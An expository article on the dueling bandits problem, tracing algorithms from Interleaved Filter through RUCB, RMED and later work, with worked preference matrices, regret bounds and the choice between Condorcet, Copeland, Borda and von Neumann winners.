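# The Dueling Bandits Problem: Learning Online from Pairwise Preferences

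## The problem as posed in 2009, and its first solution

The dueling bandits problem is a machine learning problem in which a learner has to find the best of several options by comparing them two at a time. The comparisons are noisy, so the better option usually wins but not always, and the learner sees only which of the two won. Each comparison also shows two options to a user who might have preferred a third, so the learner tries to keep the options it shows as good as possible while it searches for the best one. Yue, Broder and colleagues posed the problem in 2009, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, with search engines in mind. Researchers have since applied it to other tasks, including training language models on people's choices between answers.

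The name comes from an older problem, the multi-armed bandit. "One-armed bandit" is American slang for a slot machine, and a gambler who faces a row of them has to decide where to put each coin. Each machine, or arm, pays out at random around an average that the gambler does not know. The gambler can exploit what they have learned by playing the arm that has paid best so far, or explore by trying another that may be better. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where each arm is a treatment and each play gives one to a patient. Performance is usually measured by regret, which is what the best arm would have earned on average minus what the learner's choices earn. Good algorithms keep regret growing only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

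### Why compare instead of score

All of this assumes that the learner can observe a payoff. A search engine cannot observe how satisfied a user was, only what the user clicked. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tracked users' eye movements and compared clicks with manual relevance judgments. They found that clicks were informative but biased, which makes them hard to interpret as absolute judgments of a result. Relative preferences derived from the same clicks were reasonably accurate on average.

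Interleaving turns this into a practical test. The search engine merges the results of two ranking functions into a single list, shows it to the user, and records which function's results the user clicks. The blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008) describes an experiment in which Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims compared this method with an ordinary A/B test, where half the users see one ranking and half see the other. Interleaving made it much easier to tell which ranking people preferred, mainly because each user had the simpler task of expressing a preference between two things. Similarly, most people can say which of two soups they like better, but few can reliably score how good a soup is.

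Yue and colleagues' running example is a search system that a company installs on its internal network. The system comes with K built-in ranking functions, and nobody knows in advance which suits the company's documents. Each time an employee searches, the system can compare two of the functions, but a bad one may annoy the employee.

### Duels, gaps and regret

The K options are called arms. A duel is one noisy comparison of two arms that reveals only the winner. The preference matrix, which the learner does not know, contains the probability p_ij that arm i beats arm j for each pair of arms. These probabilities stay fixed over time, and the outcomes of duels are independent. The gap Δ_ij = p_ij − 1/2 measures how strongly arm i is preferred to arm j. The horizon T is the number of duels the learner will run.

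Here is a preference matrix for three ranking functions, with the probability that the row beats the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A is the best arm. Its gap over B is 0.1 and its gap over C is 0.3.

The strong regret of a duel is the best arm's average gap over the two arms in it, so a duel between B and C has a strong regret of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Weak regret counts only the best arm's gap over the better of the two, which is 0.1 for the same duel. Both add up over all T duels. Strong regret suits interleaved search, where the user gets a blend of both rankings and a bad one spoils half the list. Weak regret suits settings where the user can take the better of two offers and ignore the other. As Saad, Carpentier and colleagues explain in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*, a duel adds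 no weak regret if either arm is the best one, but avoiding strong regret requires the learner to pick the best arm twice.

A learner stops experimenting by picking the same arm twice, since a duel of A against A teaches it nothing. In the search example, this means showing only A's results.

Definitions of strong regret vary. Yue and colleagues define it as the sum of the two gaps, without dividing by two, which would give the duel of B and C a regret of 0.4. From here on, strong regret means the halved sum, which *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) gives as the common definition. The factor of two affects only the constants in the results below. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) instead uses "strong" for the larger of the two gaps, here 0.3, and calls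 the halved sum "average" regret. Weak and strong regret are still standard objectives. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) presents one framework for both, and for identifying the best arm.

Whichever definition applies, the learner never observes its own regret. If B beats C, the result does not directly show how far either one falls short of A. Yue and colleagues therefore class dueling bandits as a partial monitoring problem, in which the learner must infer its loss from other signals. For some partial monitoring problems, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million duels, when the environment may be adversarial. In dueling bandits, fixed win probabilities make logarithmic regret possible.

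### What the 2009 paper assumes

Yue and colleagues impose three conditions on the preference matrix. The first is that the arms have a total order, from best to worst, in which each arm beats any arm below it with probability above 1/2. This rules out cycles and makes the top arm a Condorcet winner, the voting theory term for an option that beats every other.

The second condition, strong stochastic transitivity, concerns the size of the margins. If i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by at least the larger of those two margins:

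Δ_ik ≥ max(Δ_ij, Δ_jk).

Their third condition, the stochastic triangle inequality, limits the same margin from above:

Δ_ik ≤ Δ_ij + Δ_jk.

In the table, A beats B by 0.1 and B beats C by 0.23, so the two conditions require A to beat C by between 0.23 and 0.33. The actual margin is 0.3.

These conditions follow from two familiar models of choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, each arm i has a positive strength μ_i and beats arm j with probability μ_i/(μ_i + μ_j). The form more common today uses the logarithm of the strength as a hidden score, so that the probability of winning is the logistic function of the difference in scores. The table above is a Bradley–Terry matrix with strengths 12, 8 and 3 for A, B and C. In the Gaussian model, each arm draws a random quality around its own mean, with variance 1, and the higher draw wins. When fitted to A's results against B and C, the Gaussian model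 gives B a 0.72 chance of beating C, almost the same as Bradley–Terry. Either model reduces the matrix to one number per arm. The conditions Yue and colleagues set are weaker, since many matrices satisfy the inequalities without coming from any score, but the arms must still behave much as if they were ranked on a single scale of quality.

### Interleaved Filter

Their algorithm explores first and exploits afterwards. It eliminates arms until one is left, then duels that arm against itself for the rest of the horizon. Choosing the wrong arm could add regret of order T, but if this happens with probability at most 1/T, it adds only a constant to the expected regret. The analysis can therefore focus on the regret of the exploration phase.

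Yue and colleagues give two versions of that phase. Interleaved Filter 1 works as follows.

1. Pick an arm at random as the incumbent. All the others are challengers.
2. Duel the incumbent once against each remaining challenger in turn, and record the share of duels that the incumbent has won against each.
3. Put a confidence interval around each share. After t duels against a given challenger its radius is √(log(1/δ)/t), with δ = 1/(TK²).
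4. Eliminate every challenger for which the interval lies wholly above 1/2, since the incumbent is almost certainly better.
5. If the interval for some challenger lies wholly below 1/2, eliminate the incumbent and put that challenger in its place. Discard all the records and start a new round.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no challengers remain.

With 100 arms and a million duels, log(1/δ) is about 23. The radius shrinks to 0.1 after about 2,300 duels and to 0.4 after about 144, which is roughly how many duels it takes to settle a match between arms with those gaps. In general, a match between i and j takes on the order of log(TK)/Δ_ij² duels. The K² in δ accounts for all the matches that could take place, so that their error probabilities sum to at most 1/T.

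The interleaving in step 2 is the main reason regret stays low. Suppose a mediocre arm j is the incumbent. The best arm, arm 1, is among the challengers and will defeat j after about log(TK)/Δ_1j² duels. That ends the round, so no other match in it can have lasted longer, however evenly balanced it was. Each duel has weak regret of at most Δ_1j, so the total regret from a match is at most about log(TK)/Δ_1j. By transitivity, arm 1's smallest gap is the one over the runner-up. If we call that gap Δ and assume T is at least K, the regret from any match is at most of order (log T)/Δ.

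Under strong regret, each duel can add a lot of regret, because the challenger i may be far worse than the incumbent. But if arm 1's gap over i is much larger than its gap over the incumbent, then by the triangle inequality the incumbent must beat i by a wide margin, and it eliminates i quickly. The bound per match therefore still holds, with a larger constant.

How many rounds will there be? Number the arms from best to worst, and suppose the first incumbent is the worst arm, K. Each new incumbent is better than the last. Transitivity makes a better challenger at least as likely to take over as a worse one, so the slowest case to consider is the one in which all the better arms are equally likely. The sequence of incumbents is then a random walk that jumps from arm j to a uniformly random arm above it. Consider the moment at which the walk first lands among the top i arms. It is equally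 likely to land on any of them, so it hits arm i itself with probability 1/i. The expected number of incumbents is therefore

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K−1)),

which grows like log K. For 100 arms it is about 6. Each round has fewer than K matches, and the regret of Interleaved Filter 1 comes to the order of (K log K/Δ) log T.

Interleaved Filter 2 removes the factor log K by adding a pruning step. When a challenger unseats the incumbent, the algorithm also discards every arm that is trailing the old incumbent, even if the evidence against that arm falls short of the usual confidence. Transitivity justifies this. Let b be the new incumbent and c a trailing arm. If c were better than b, it would be at least as likely as b to beat the old incumbent. Yet over the same number of duels, n, b won by a decisive margin while c won no more than half. For c to be the better arm, the two records together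 would have to deviate from their expected values by more than √(n log(1/δ)) wins. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values, the probability of such a deviation is at most δ.

An arm worse than the current incumbent has at least an even chance of trailing when the round ends and being dropped, whereas in the first version it might remain for many rounds. On average, it therefore plays at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 matches against superior incumbents. Matches against inferior incumbents add fewer than two more per arm, averaged over the arms. The expected total is below 4K matches, and the expected regret falls to the order of (K/Δ) log T. For 100 arms the improvement is modest, from a ceiling of about 600 matches to one of about 400. The improvement is mainly of theoretical interest, because no algorithm can beat the new regret bound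 by more than a constant factor.

### The matching lower bound

To prove that limit, Yue and colleagues build K variants of the problem that are hard to tell apart. In variant 1, arm 1 is the best, the rest follow in numerical order, and every arm beats every arm below it by the same gap Δ. Variant j is the same except that arm j moves to the top. The odds in variants 1 and j differ only for duels involving arm j, so only those duels can help distinguish the two. Each yields little information, at most 16Δ² in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data separate two probability distributions.

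An algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T must play arm j nearly all the time in variant j, but not in variant 1. (An algorithm whose regret grows faster than this already does worse than the bound.) To behave so differently in the two variants, the algorithm needs information of order log T, which it can collect only by dueling arm j about (log T)/Δ² times. This holds even in variant 1, where arm j is a poor choice and every such duel adds at least Δ/2 to the regret. Adding this up over all the arms except the best gives regret of order (K/Δ) log T, the same as the upper bound for Interleaved Filter 2.

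This is a worst-case result. All the gaps in the construction are equal, so the argument doesn't establish how little regret a learner might achieve on an easier matrix, with a close runner-up and many arms far behind. It also applies only to strong regret. A duel between arm j and the best arm incurs no weak regret, so a learner could gather the necessary information without any weak regret if it knew which arm to hold fixed. Expert opinion on how much this distinction matters has shifted. Busa-Fekete and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, for a known horizon, the different definitions of regret do not lead to a fundamentally different problem. In the 2021 version of the same survey, Bengs and colleagues call the distinction theoretically important and credit Bangrui Chen and Peter Frazier's 2017 work with showing this.

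### Why a knockout tournament fails

Finding the largest of K items using unreliable comparisons was already a well-studied problem in 2009. In a 1994 paper, Uriel Feige, Prabhakar Raghavan, David Peleg and Eli Upfal arranged the items in a tree and ran small tournaments, each continuing until one item won with high confidence and moved up. With a minimum margin of Δ, this takes on the order of K log(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons, where δ is the permitted chance of error. If every comparison counts equally, that number is hard to reduce.

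Some comparisons add more regret than others. Suppose the tournament pairs two poor arms, each 0.4 behind the best but only 0.01 apart from each other. Separating them takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 duels. Each duel adds 0.4 to the regret, so the learner incurs about 4,000 in regret to find out which poor arm is slightly better. Duels against the best arm would have eliminated either of them in about 1/0.4², or six, duels. (Both figures omit the same logarithmic factor for confidence.) This wasted regret grows without limit as the two poor arms get closer together, even though the gap between the two best arms, the only gap that appears in the bound for Interleaved Filter, stays the same.

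Interleaved Filter can also start with a poor arm as incumbent and a challenger nearly equal to it. But the best arm faces the same incumbent at the same time and beats it after a few duels, and the algorithm then abandons the undecided match. More broadly, Yue and colleagues contrast Interleaved Filter with methods that look for a good arm without counting regret, such as successive elimination. Those methods sample every surviving arm equally, at least 1/Δ² times each. In Interleaved Filter, on the order of log K arms serve as incumbents and play many duels, while most of the others play few before they are eliminated.

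### The 2012 journal version

*The K-armed dueling bandits problem* (2012) is a revised account by the same authors. Its abstract drops the "(almost)" that qualified "optimal regret bounds" in 2009. Lin's (2016) lecture slides on the journal article, which share its title, present a single Interleaved Filter with pruning built in. The slides define strong regret as the larger of the two gaps instead of their sum. The regret bound remains of order (K/Δ) log T.

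A more substantial change doubles the confidence radius to √(4 log(1/δ)/t). The algorithm checks its intervals after every duel and could draw a false conclusion each time, so the revised proof adds up the risk over all the checks in a match. The old radius would have been wide enough for ordinary eliminations but not for pruning, where a risk of δ = 1/(TK²) at each of T possible stopping times adds up to 1/K², far more than the 1/T that the argument allows. The wider radius brings the risk within that limit but requires roughly four times as many duels per match.

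Both versions need to know T in advance, because δ depends on it, and both depend heavily on strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose the best arm beats the incumbent by only 0.01 while a lesser arm beats it by 0.3. Transitivity rules this out, but real users might well have such preferences. With 100 arms, a horizon of a million and the 2009 radius, the lesser arm would replace the incumbent after about 250 duels. In about a third of runs, the best arm would be trailing the incumbent at that point, and pruning would permanently discard it.

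## Finding an arm that beats every other, 2011 onward

Real search users violate strong stochastic transitivity. In *Beat the Mean Bandit*, Yue and Joachims (2011) report interleaving experiments with six retrieval functions, A to F, in the search engine of arXiv.org, an online archive of research papers. The six have a total order, but A beats B by 0.05 and B beats D by 0.06, while A beats D by only 0.04. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat D by at least 0.06.

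Yue and Joachims therefore weaken the condition by a factor γ ≥ 1. With arm 1 as the best arm and j ranked above k, they require

γΔ_1k ≥ max(Δ_1j, Δ_jk).

Setting γ = 1 restores the old condition for these arms, and the arXiv data require γ = 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. The total order and the triangle inequality remain as assumptions.

### Beat the Mean

Interleaved Filter, the 2009 algorithm that tests all challengers against one incumbent, can fail under the weaker condition. If every arm loses most heavily to the arm ranked just above it, the algorithm may climb the ranking one place at a time. It then goes through about K incumbents instead of log K, and its regret can grow as K².

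Yue and Joachims propose Beat the Mean, an algorithm with no incumbent. At each step it takes the arm with the fewest recorded duels and compares it with a random remaining arm, so each arm's share of wins estimates how well it does against the average remaining arm. When the lowest share falls clearly below the highest, the algorithm drops the arm with the lowest share. It also deletes every duel against that arm from the other arms' records, because the dropped arm no longer counts toward the average.

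Beat the Mean removes only the arm with the lowest average, because the best arm need not have the highest. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the algorithm so that two separate runs will probably make the same comparisons, gives an example with γ = 1.5. Arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.55 and arm 3 with probability 0.80, but arm 2 beats arm 3 with probability 0.95. Counting a duel against itself as 1/2, arm 1 averages 0.617 and arm 2 averages 0.633. A rule that removed every arm clearly below the leader would eventually discard arm 1, the best arm.

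With high probability, the regret of Beat the Mean is at most of order (γ⁷K/Δ) log T, where Δ is again the best arm's smallest gap. When γ = 1, this bound has the same order as the one for Interleaved Filter, which holds only on average. In simulations with up to 500 arms, Interleaved Filter's regret varied far more from run to run than Beat the Mean's, and at γ = 1.3 Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than the number of arms.

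The seventh power of γ has little effect on the bound when γ is close to 1, which Yue and Joachims thought typical. For the arXiv data it multiplies the bound by 17. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) reported much larger values for another search dataset, where each ranker sorts documents by a single feature such as PageRank. Sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers needed γ of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3, which gives seventh powers of about 63,000, 28 million and 530 billion. (The paper states the condition in terms of win probabilities, but γ would never have to exceed 2 on that scale, so these values must refer to gaps.) The learner also has to know γ in advance. It may choose the wrong arm if the value is too low, and it uses more duels than necessary if the value is too high.

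### Assuming only a Condorcet winner

In *Generic Exploration and K-Armed Voting Bandits* (2013), Urvoy, Clerot and colleagues dropped the assumption that the arms have a total order. One version of their algorithm SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis of VAriables for Generic Exploration) assumes only that some arm, called the Condorcet winner, beats every other. The rest may beat one another in cycles. This assumption is much safer for search data. When Zoghi and colleagues examined subsets of their 64 rankers, more than 97% of the subsets at every size had a Condorcet winner. The share with a total order fell rapidly as the subsets grew, because a single cycle rules one out.

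Condorcet SAVAGE duels random pairs until one arm beats another by a clear margin, then drops the loser. For fixed gaps, its regret bound is of order K² log T. Without transitivity, a result between two arms implies nothing about how either would do against a third, so a conservative algorithm tests every pair. With 64 arms there are 2,016 pairs, and only 63 of them include the best arm.

### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

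Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), makes the same assumption but chooses its pairs more selectively. It adapts a standard method for ordinary bandits, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payoff and plays the arm with the highest total. RUCB keeps a table of wins, in which w_ij is the number of times arm i has beaten arm j. At duel number t, it does the following.

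1. For every pair, compute an optimistic estimate of the probability that i beats j: u_ij = w_ij/(w_ij + w_ji) + √(α ln t/(w_ij + w_ji)). A pair that has never met gets a value above 1/2, and u_ii is always 1/2. The constant α sets the size of the bonus.
2. Pick as champion any arm c for which u_cj is at least 1/2 against every j. If there is none, pick an arm at random.
3. Pick as challenger the arm d with the highest u_dc, the one that might beat the champion most often.
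4. Duel c against d and add the result to the table.

The bonus favors the champion in step 2 and its opponents in step 3. An arm can therefore easily become champion, but it duels itself only when no other arm has a plausible chance of beating it.

Suppose that α is 0.51, that 10,000 duels have taken place, and that arm i has won 45% of its duels against j. If the two arms have met 1,000 times, the bonus is 0.069, so u_ij is 0.519 and i could still be champion. If they have met 2,000 times, u_ij is 0.498 and i is ruled out. But the bonus grows slowly with t, so if they do not meet again, u_ij rises to 0.504 by duel 100,000 and i is again eligible. This is why RUCB, unlike Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean and SAVAGE, does not need to know the horizon T. It never commits to one arm, but it returns to the losing arms less and less often. An algorithm that needs T could restart repeatedly with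 longer horizons, but its regret would then grow as (log T)².

Two arms can duel only a limited number of times. When i is champion and j is challenger, u_ij is at least 1/2, and u_ji is at least arm 1's optimistic estimate against i, which with high probability is no lower than the true p_1i. The two estimates add up to 1 plus twice the bonus, so twice the bonus must be at least p_1i − 1/2, the best arm's gap over i, written Δ_1i. The bonus shrinks as the pair duels more, and this condition fails after about 4α ln t/Δ_1i² duels.

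The argument covers each pair separately, so summing over all pairs gives a bound of order K² log T, no better than SAVAGE's. The conference version, *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2014), added randomization to the choice of champion and reduced the bound to order K log T, which matches the order of the 2009 lower bound.

In the 2013 experiments, Zoghi and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers, for up to 4.5 million duels. RUCB eventually accumulated between a fifth and a tenth of the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE. The theory does not explain this success. The proof covers the α = 0.51 used in the experiments, since it requires only that α exceed 1/2, but a constant in the bound grows very large as α approaches 1/2. At α = 0.51, with 16 arms and a 10% chance of failure, the constant is about 10²⁵⁶.

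### The cost of ruling out an arm

The 2009 lower bound covers the worst case, in which every gap is the same. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, derived a bound for each individual preference matrix. Take any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on all matrices with a Condorcet winner. For large T, its expected strong regret is at least

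ln T × Σ_{i≠1} min_{j beats i} (Δ_1i + Δ_1j) / (2 d(p_ij, 1/2)),

where d(p, 1/2) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin with bias p and a fair one.

The sum has one term for each losing arm. To rule out arm i, the learner needs to establish only one defeat, against any arm j that beats it. Each duel between i and j supplies d(p_ij, 1/2) units of evidence on average, and the learner needs ln T in total, so it takes ln T/d(p_ij, 1/2) duels. Each duel adds (Δ_1i + Δ_1j)/2 to the regret. The minimum selects the opponent j that lets the learner rule out i with the least regret.

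That opponent is often the best arm, because its own gap is zero, which halves the regret of a duel when the alternatives are about as bad as i. Komiyama and colleagues constructed a four-arm matrix in which it is not:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Arm 2 | 0.40 | – | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Arm 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | 0.90 |
| Arm 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |

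Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner, but it beats each of the other three arms with probability only 0.6. Among those three, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each with probability 0.9. A duel between arms 2 and 1 adds 0.05 to the regret and supplies evidence of d(0.4, 1/2) = 0.0201 against arm 2, so ruling out arm 2 this way adds 0.05/0.0201 × ln T, or about 2.48 ln T, to the regret. A duel between arms 2 and 4 adds twice as much regret, 0.1, but supplies evidence of 0.368, so the total is only about 0.27 ln T. Over a million duels, ruling out all three losing arms adds about 103 to the regret if each one duels arm 1, and about 11 if each one duels the arm that beats it in the cycle.

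If all gaps equal a small Δ, arm 1 is the opponent that minimizes each term, and each term is about 1/(4Δ), which matches the K/Δ of the worst-case bound. Komiyama and colleagues also proved that the formula stays the same for a learner that knows the arms have a total order, so this knowledge does not reduce regret in the long run.

### A likelihood rule

Komiyama and colleagues built an algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), around the same measure of evidence. For each arm i it computes

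I_i = Σ_j N_ij d(p̂_ij, 1/2),

where N_ij is the number of duels between i and j, p̂_ij is the share that i has won, and the sum covers only opponents against which that share is at most 1/2. The algorithm treats exp(−I_i) as the likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner. If an arm's only losing record is 40 wins in 100 duels, I_i is 2.0 and the likelihood is 0.13. With 10 wins in 100, I_i is 36.8 and the likelihood is about 10⁻¹⁶.

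The arm with the smallest I is the current favorite. Any arm for which I_i exceeds the favorite's value by no more than ln t + f(K), where f(K) is an allowance for the number of arms, stays a candidate and soon gets another duel. At the millionth duel ln t is 13.8, so the arm with 40 wins is still a candidate and the arm with 10 wins is not, unless f(K) is large.

The versions of RMED differ in how they choose a candidate's opponent. RMED1 normally uses the favorite. RMED2 estimates which opponent would add the least regret in ruling out the candidate, and to make this estimate it keeps sampling every pair at a very low rate, of order log log t. Komiyama and colleagues proved that the regret of a variant of RMED2 that is given the horizon in advance matches the lower bound, including the constant in front of ln T, which no earlier dueling bandit algorithm had achieved.

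They then simulated duels from five datasets: the six arXiv retrieval functions, the cyclic matrix above, an artificial ranking of eight arms, the preferences of 5,000 Japanese people among 16 kinds of sushi, and sets of 16 and 64 rankers from a Microsoft search dataset. They averaged results over 1,000 runs, or 100 for the Microsoft data. RUCB did best among the older algorithms, and its randomized and original versions performed about equally. RMED1 had less than half RUCB's regret on every dataset except the cyclic one, where RMED2 did much better than RMED1.

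Cycles that matter this much seem to be uncommon in search. For the 16 Microsoft rankers, the best possible choice of opponents would have saved less than 1.2% on average compared with always using the best arm. Komiyama and colleagues also left out the sets of Microsoft rankers that had no Condorcet winner, which made up fewer than one in ten.

### Random draws and weak regret

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) applies Thompson's 1933 idea of choosing by random draws. For each pair of arms, the algorithm draws a win probability at random from those that the results so far make plausible. It picks the arm that beats the most others in this draw, then uses a second draw to select its opponent. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the regret bound as K² log T in general and K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner. In the latter bound, the second term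 shrinks relative to the first as T grows, but slowly. For 64 arms and a million duels, it is still about 12 times as large, ignoring constants.

Under weak regret, the logarithm of T disappears because duels that include the best arm add no regret. A learner that keeps its presumed best arm in every duel can therefore keep testing challengers forever while its total regret stays finite. Chen and Frazier's 2017 algorithm, Winner Stays, works this way. Wang and Ding count a regret of 1 for every duel without the best arm. For fixed gaps, they give the regret of Winner Stays as order K log K when the arms have a total order and K² when there is only a Condorcet winner. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues reached order K in 2024 by a different method. Wang and Ding's algorithm is the first of the Winner Stays type to reach order K without a total order, although it requires that no two arms be exactly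 tied.

### How many duels identify the winner

Sometimes the aim is only to name the best arm with an error probability of at most δ, and every duel costs the same. The direct approach is to confirm that the winner beats each of the others, which takes on the order of

log(1/δ) × Σ_{i≠1} 1/Δ_1i²

duels. An algorithm that Arnab Maiti and colleagues published in 2024 achieves this. It is a poor route when the winner wins narrowly, because, as in the cyclic example, other arms may refute the losers much faster. Zohar Karnin's 2016 method uses such opponents, but the bound on its search for them contains a term that grows as K².

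Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, determined how much this search has to cost. For a losing arm i, line up the arms that beat it from the widest margin to the narrowest, and let g_i be the margin of the one in place s_i. Finding an opponent at least that strong means trying about K/s_i arms, with about 1/g_i² duels each. The learner then has to confirm the defeat. The two costs are of order

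- search: Σ_i K/(s_i g_i²) + log(1/δ) × max_i K/(s_i g_i²)
- confirmation: log(1/δ) × Σ_i 1/g_i²

A small s_i means a strong opponent, which is quick to confirm but hard to find. Without knowing the margins, the algorithm of Saad, Thuot and Verzelen matches the number of comparisons needed by the best compromise or by the direct approach, whichever is lower.

Suppose the winner beats each of 100 other arms by only 0.01, while each of those arms loses to about half of the rest by 0.2. For δ = 0.05, the direct approach takes on the order of 3 million duels, while searching for strong opponents takes about 13,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which are not small, since one of them is raised to the sixth power.

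In the same paper, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen proved a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. For any reliable algorithm and any matrix without ties, there is another matrix with the same winner and the same margins g_i on which that algorithm needs this many duels with probability at least δ. The problem is hard because the algorithm doesn't know which pairs are informative. In simulations with 100 to 900 arms, the number of duels needed grew much faster for Karnin's method than for the new algorithm.

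Wang and Ding approach identification with knockout tournaments, the method that wasted regret in 2009 by separating nearly equal poor arms. Starting from one arm, their algorithm adds blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more arms, holds a tournament within each block, and matches its winner against the current champion. Only the matches that involve the Condorcet winner have to come out right, so cycles among the others do no harm. Larger blocks get a larger share of the permitted error, which keeps the total proportional to K. The expected number of duels is at most of order

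(K/Δ_min²) × (log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ_min)),

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between any two arms. This has no logarithmic factor in K, unlike the bound of Saad, Thuot and Verzelen. But it can be far larger when two arms are close, even if both are poor.

Tournaments therefore still need many duels when losing arms are nearly equal. In Wang and Ding's simulations, each halving of the gap between the other arms multiplied the number of duels by about 4.6, even though the winner's gap stayed at 0.30. A learner that knows some lower bound g on the winner's smallest gap can avoid this by stopping every match after about log(1/δ′)/g² duels, where δ′ is the error allowed in that match, and advancing whichever arm is ahead. Learning such a g along the way without losing the guarantees is an open problem.

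## What to look for when no arm beats every other, 2013 onward

A group of people can have cyclic preferences even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three arms in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every arm loses to some other arm, so there is no Condorcet winner.

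In search, how often no ranker beats every other depends on how people read the results. The earlier finding that more than 97% of sets of rankers had a Condorcet winner came from simulated users looking for one specific page. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) also simulated other kinds of user. They ran 400,000 interleaved comparisons between each pair of 136 rankers from a Microsoft dataset, generating the clicks from experts' relevance labels. One ranker beat all the others when users wanted a specific page or examined every result, but none did when users wanted to learn about several sides of a topic and kept reading after finding a good document. Using the results for this last kind of user, they drew 10,000 random sets of rankers of each size and found that the share with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. They suspect that cycles show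 up more when users read further down the list.

In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) repeated the test and called the assumption "too unreliable to be practical". They think the model in which the user keeps reading is more realistic, but neither group tested this on real clicks.

Algorithms that assume a Condorcet winner can fail badly when there isn't one. RUCB's regret grew in proportion to the number of duels on five of these rankers, chosen so that none beat all the others. Once RUCB has learned that each arm loses to some other, usually no arm qualifies as champion, so it picks one at random and never settles on a single arm.

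### Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners

A Copeland winner is an arm that beats the largest number of other arms. A Borda winner has the highest average probability of beating the others. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) credits Urvoy and colleagues' 2013 paper with first suggesting the Borda winner for this problem. Dudík and colleagues added the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of arms that beats or ties every arm on average. All three always exist, although several arms may tie.

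Two small matrices show how they differ. As before, each entry is the probability that the row beats the column.

| First matrix | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

| Second matrix | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The criteria select the following arms:

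| | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | A | none |
| Copeland | A | A, B and C tie |
| Borda | B, average 0.745 | A, average 0.65 |
| Von Neumann | A | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 |

To check the mixture, compute its chance of winning against each arm:

- against A: 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.5
- against B: 1/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5
- against C: 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.5

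In a three-arm cycle, each arm's weight is proportional to the gap between the other two. C gets most of the weight because A beats B by so much.

On the first matrix, Zoghi and colleagues, who developed RUCB, argued for A over B. If the goal is to please users, and users prefer A to B, it does not matter how either arm does against C. B's high average also depends entirely on C, since A would be the Borda winner as well if C were removed.

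The case for B is that A beats it only narrowly. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, write that when the Borda and Condorcet winners differ, the Borda winner can reflect the underlying preferences better and is more robust to estimation errors. If A's true chance of beating B were 0.49 instead of 0.51, B would be the Condorcet winner, and it takes on the order of 10,000 duels to tell these cases apart. The same change moves each Borda average by only 0.01, and B has the higher average either way.

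The Copeland winner has the advantage of agreeing with the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. But the Copeland criterion counts a win by 0.01 the same as a win by 0.5, and it often produces ties. Adding a copy of an existing arm can also change the winner. If the second matrix gains a copy of B, A has two wins and becomes the only Copeland winner. If it gains a copy of A instead, the only Copeland winner is C. Copies can also change the Borda winner, which is B when there are five copies of C. Dudík and colleagues regard this sensitivity to copies as a serious flaw, since a large set of candidates may contain many that behave identically.

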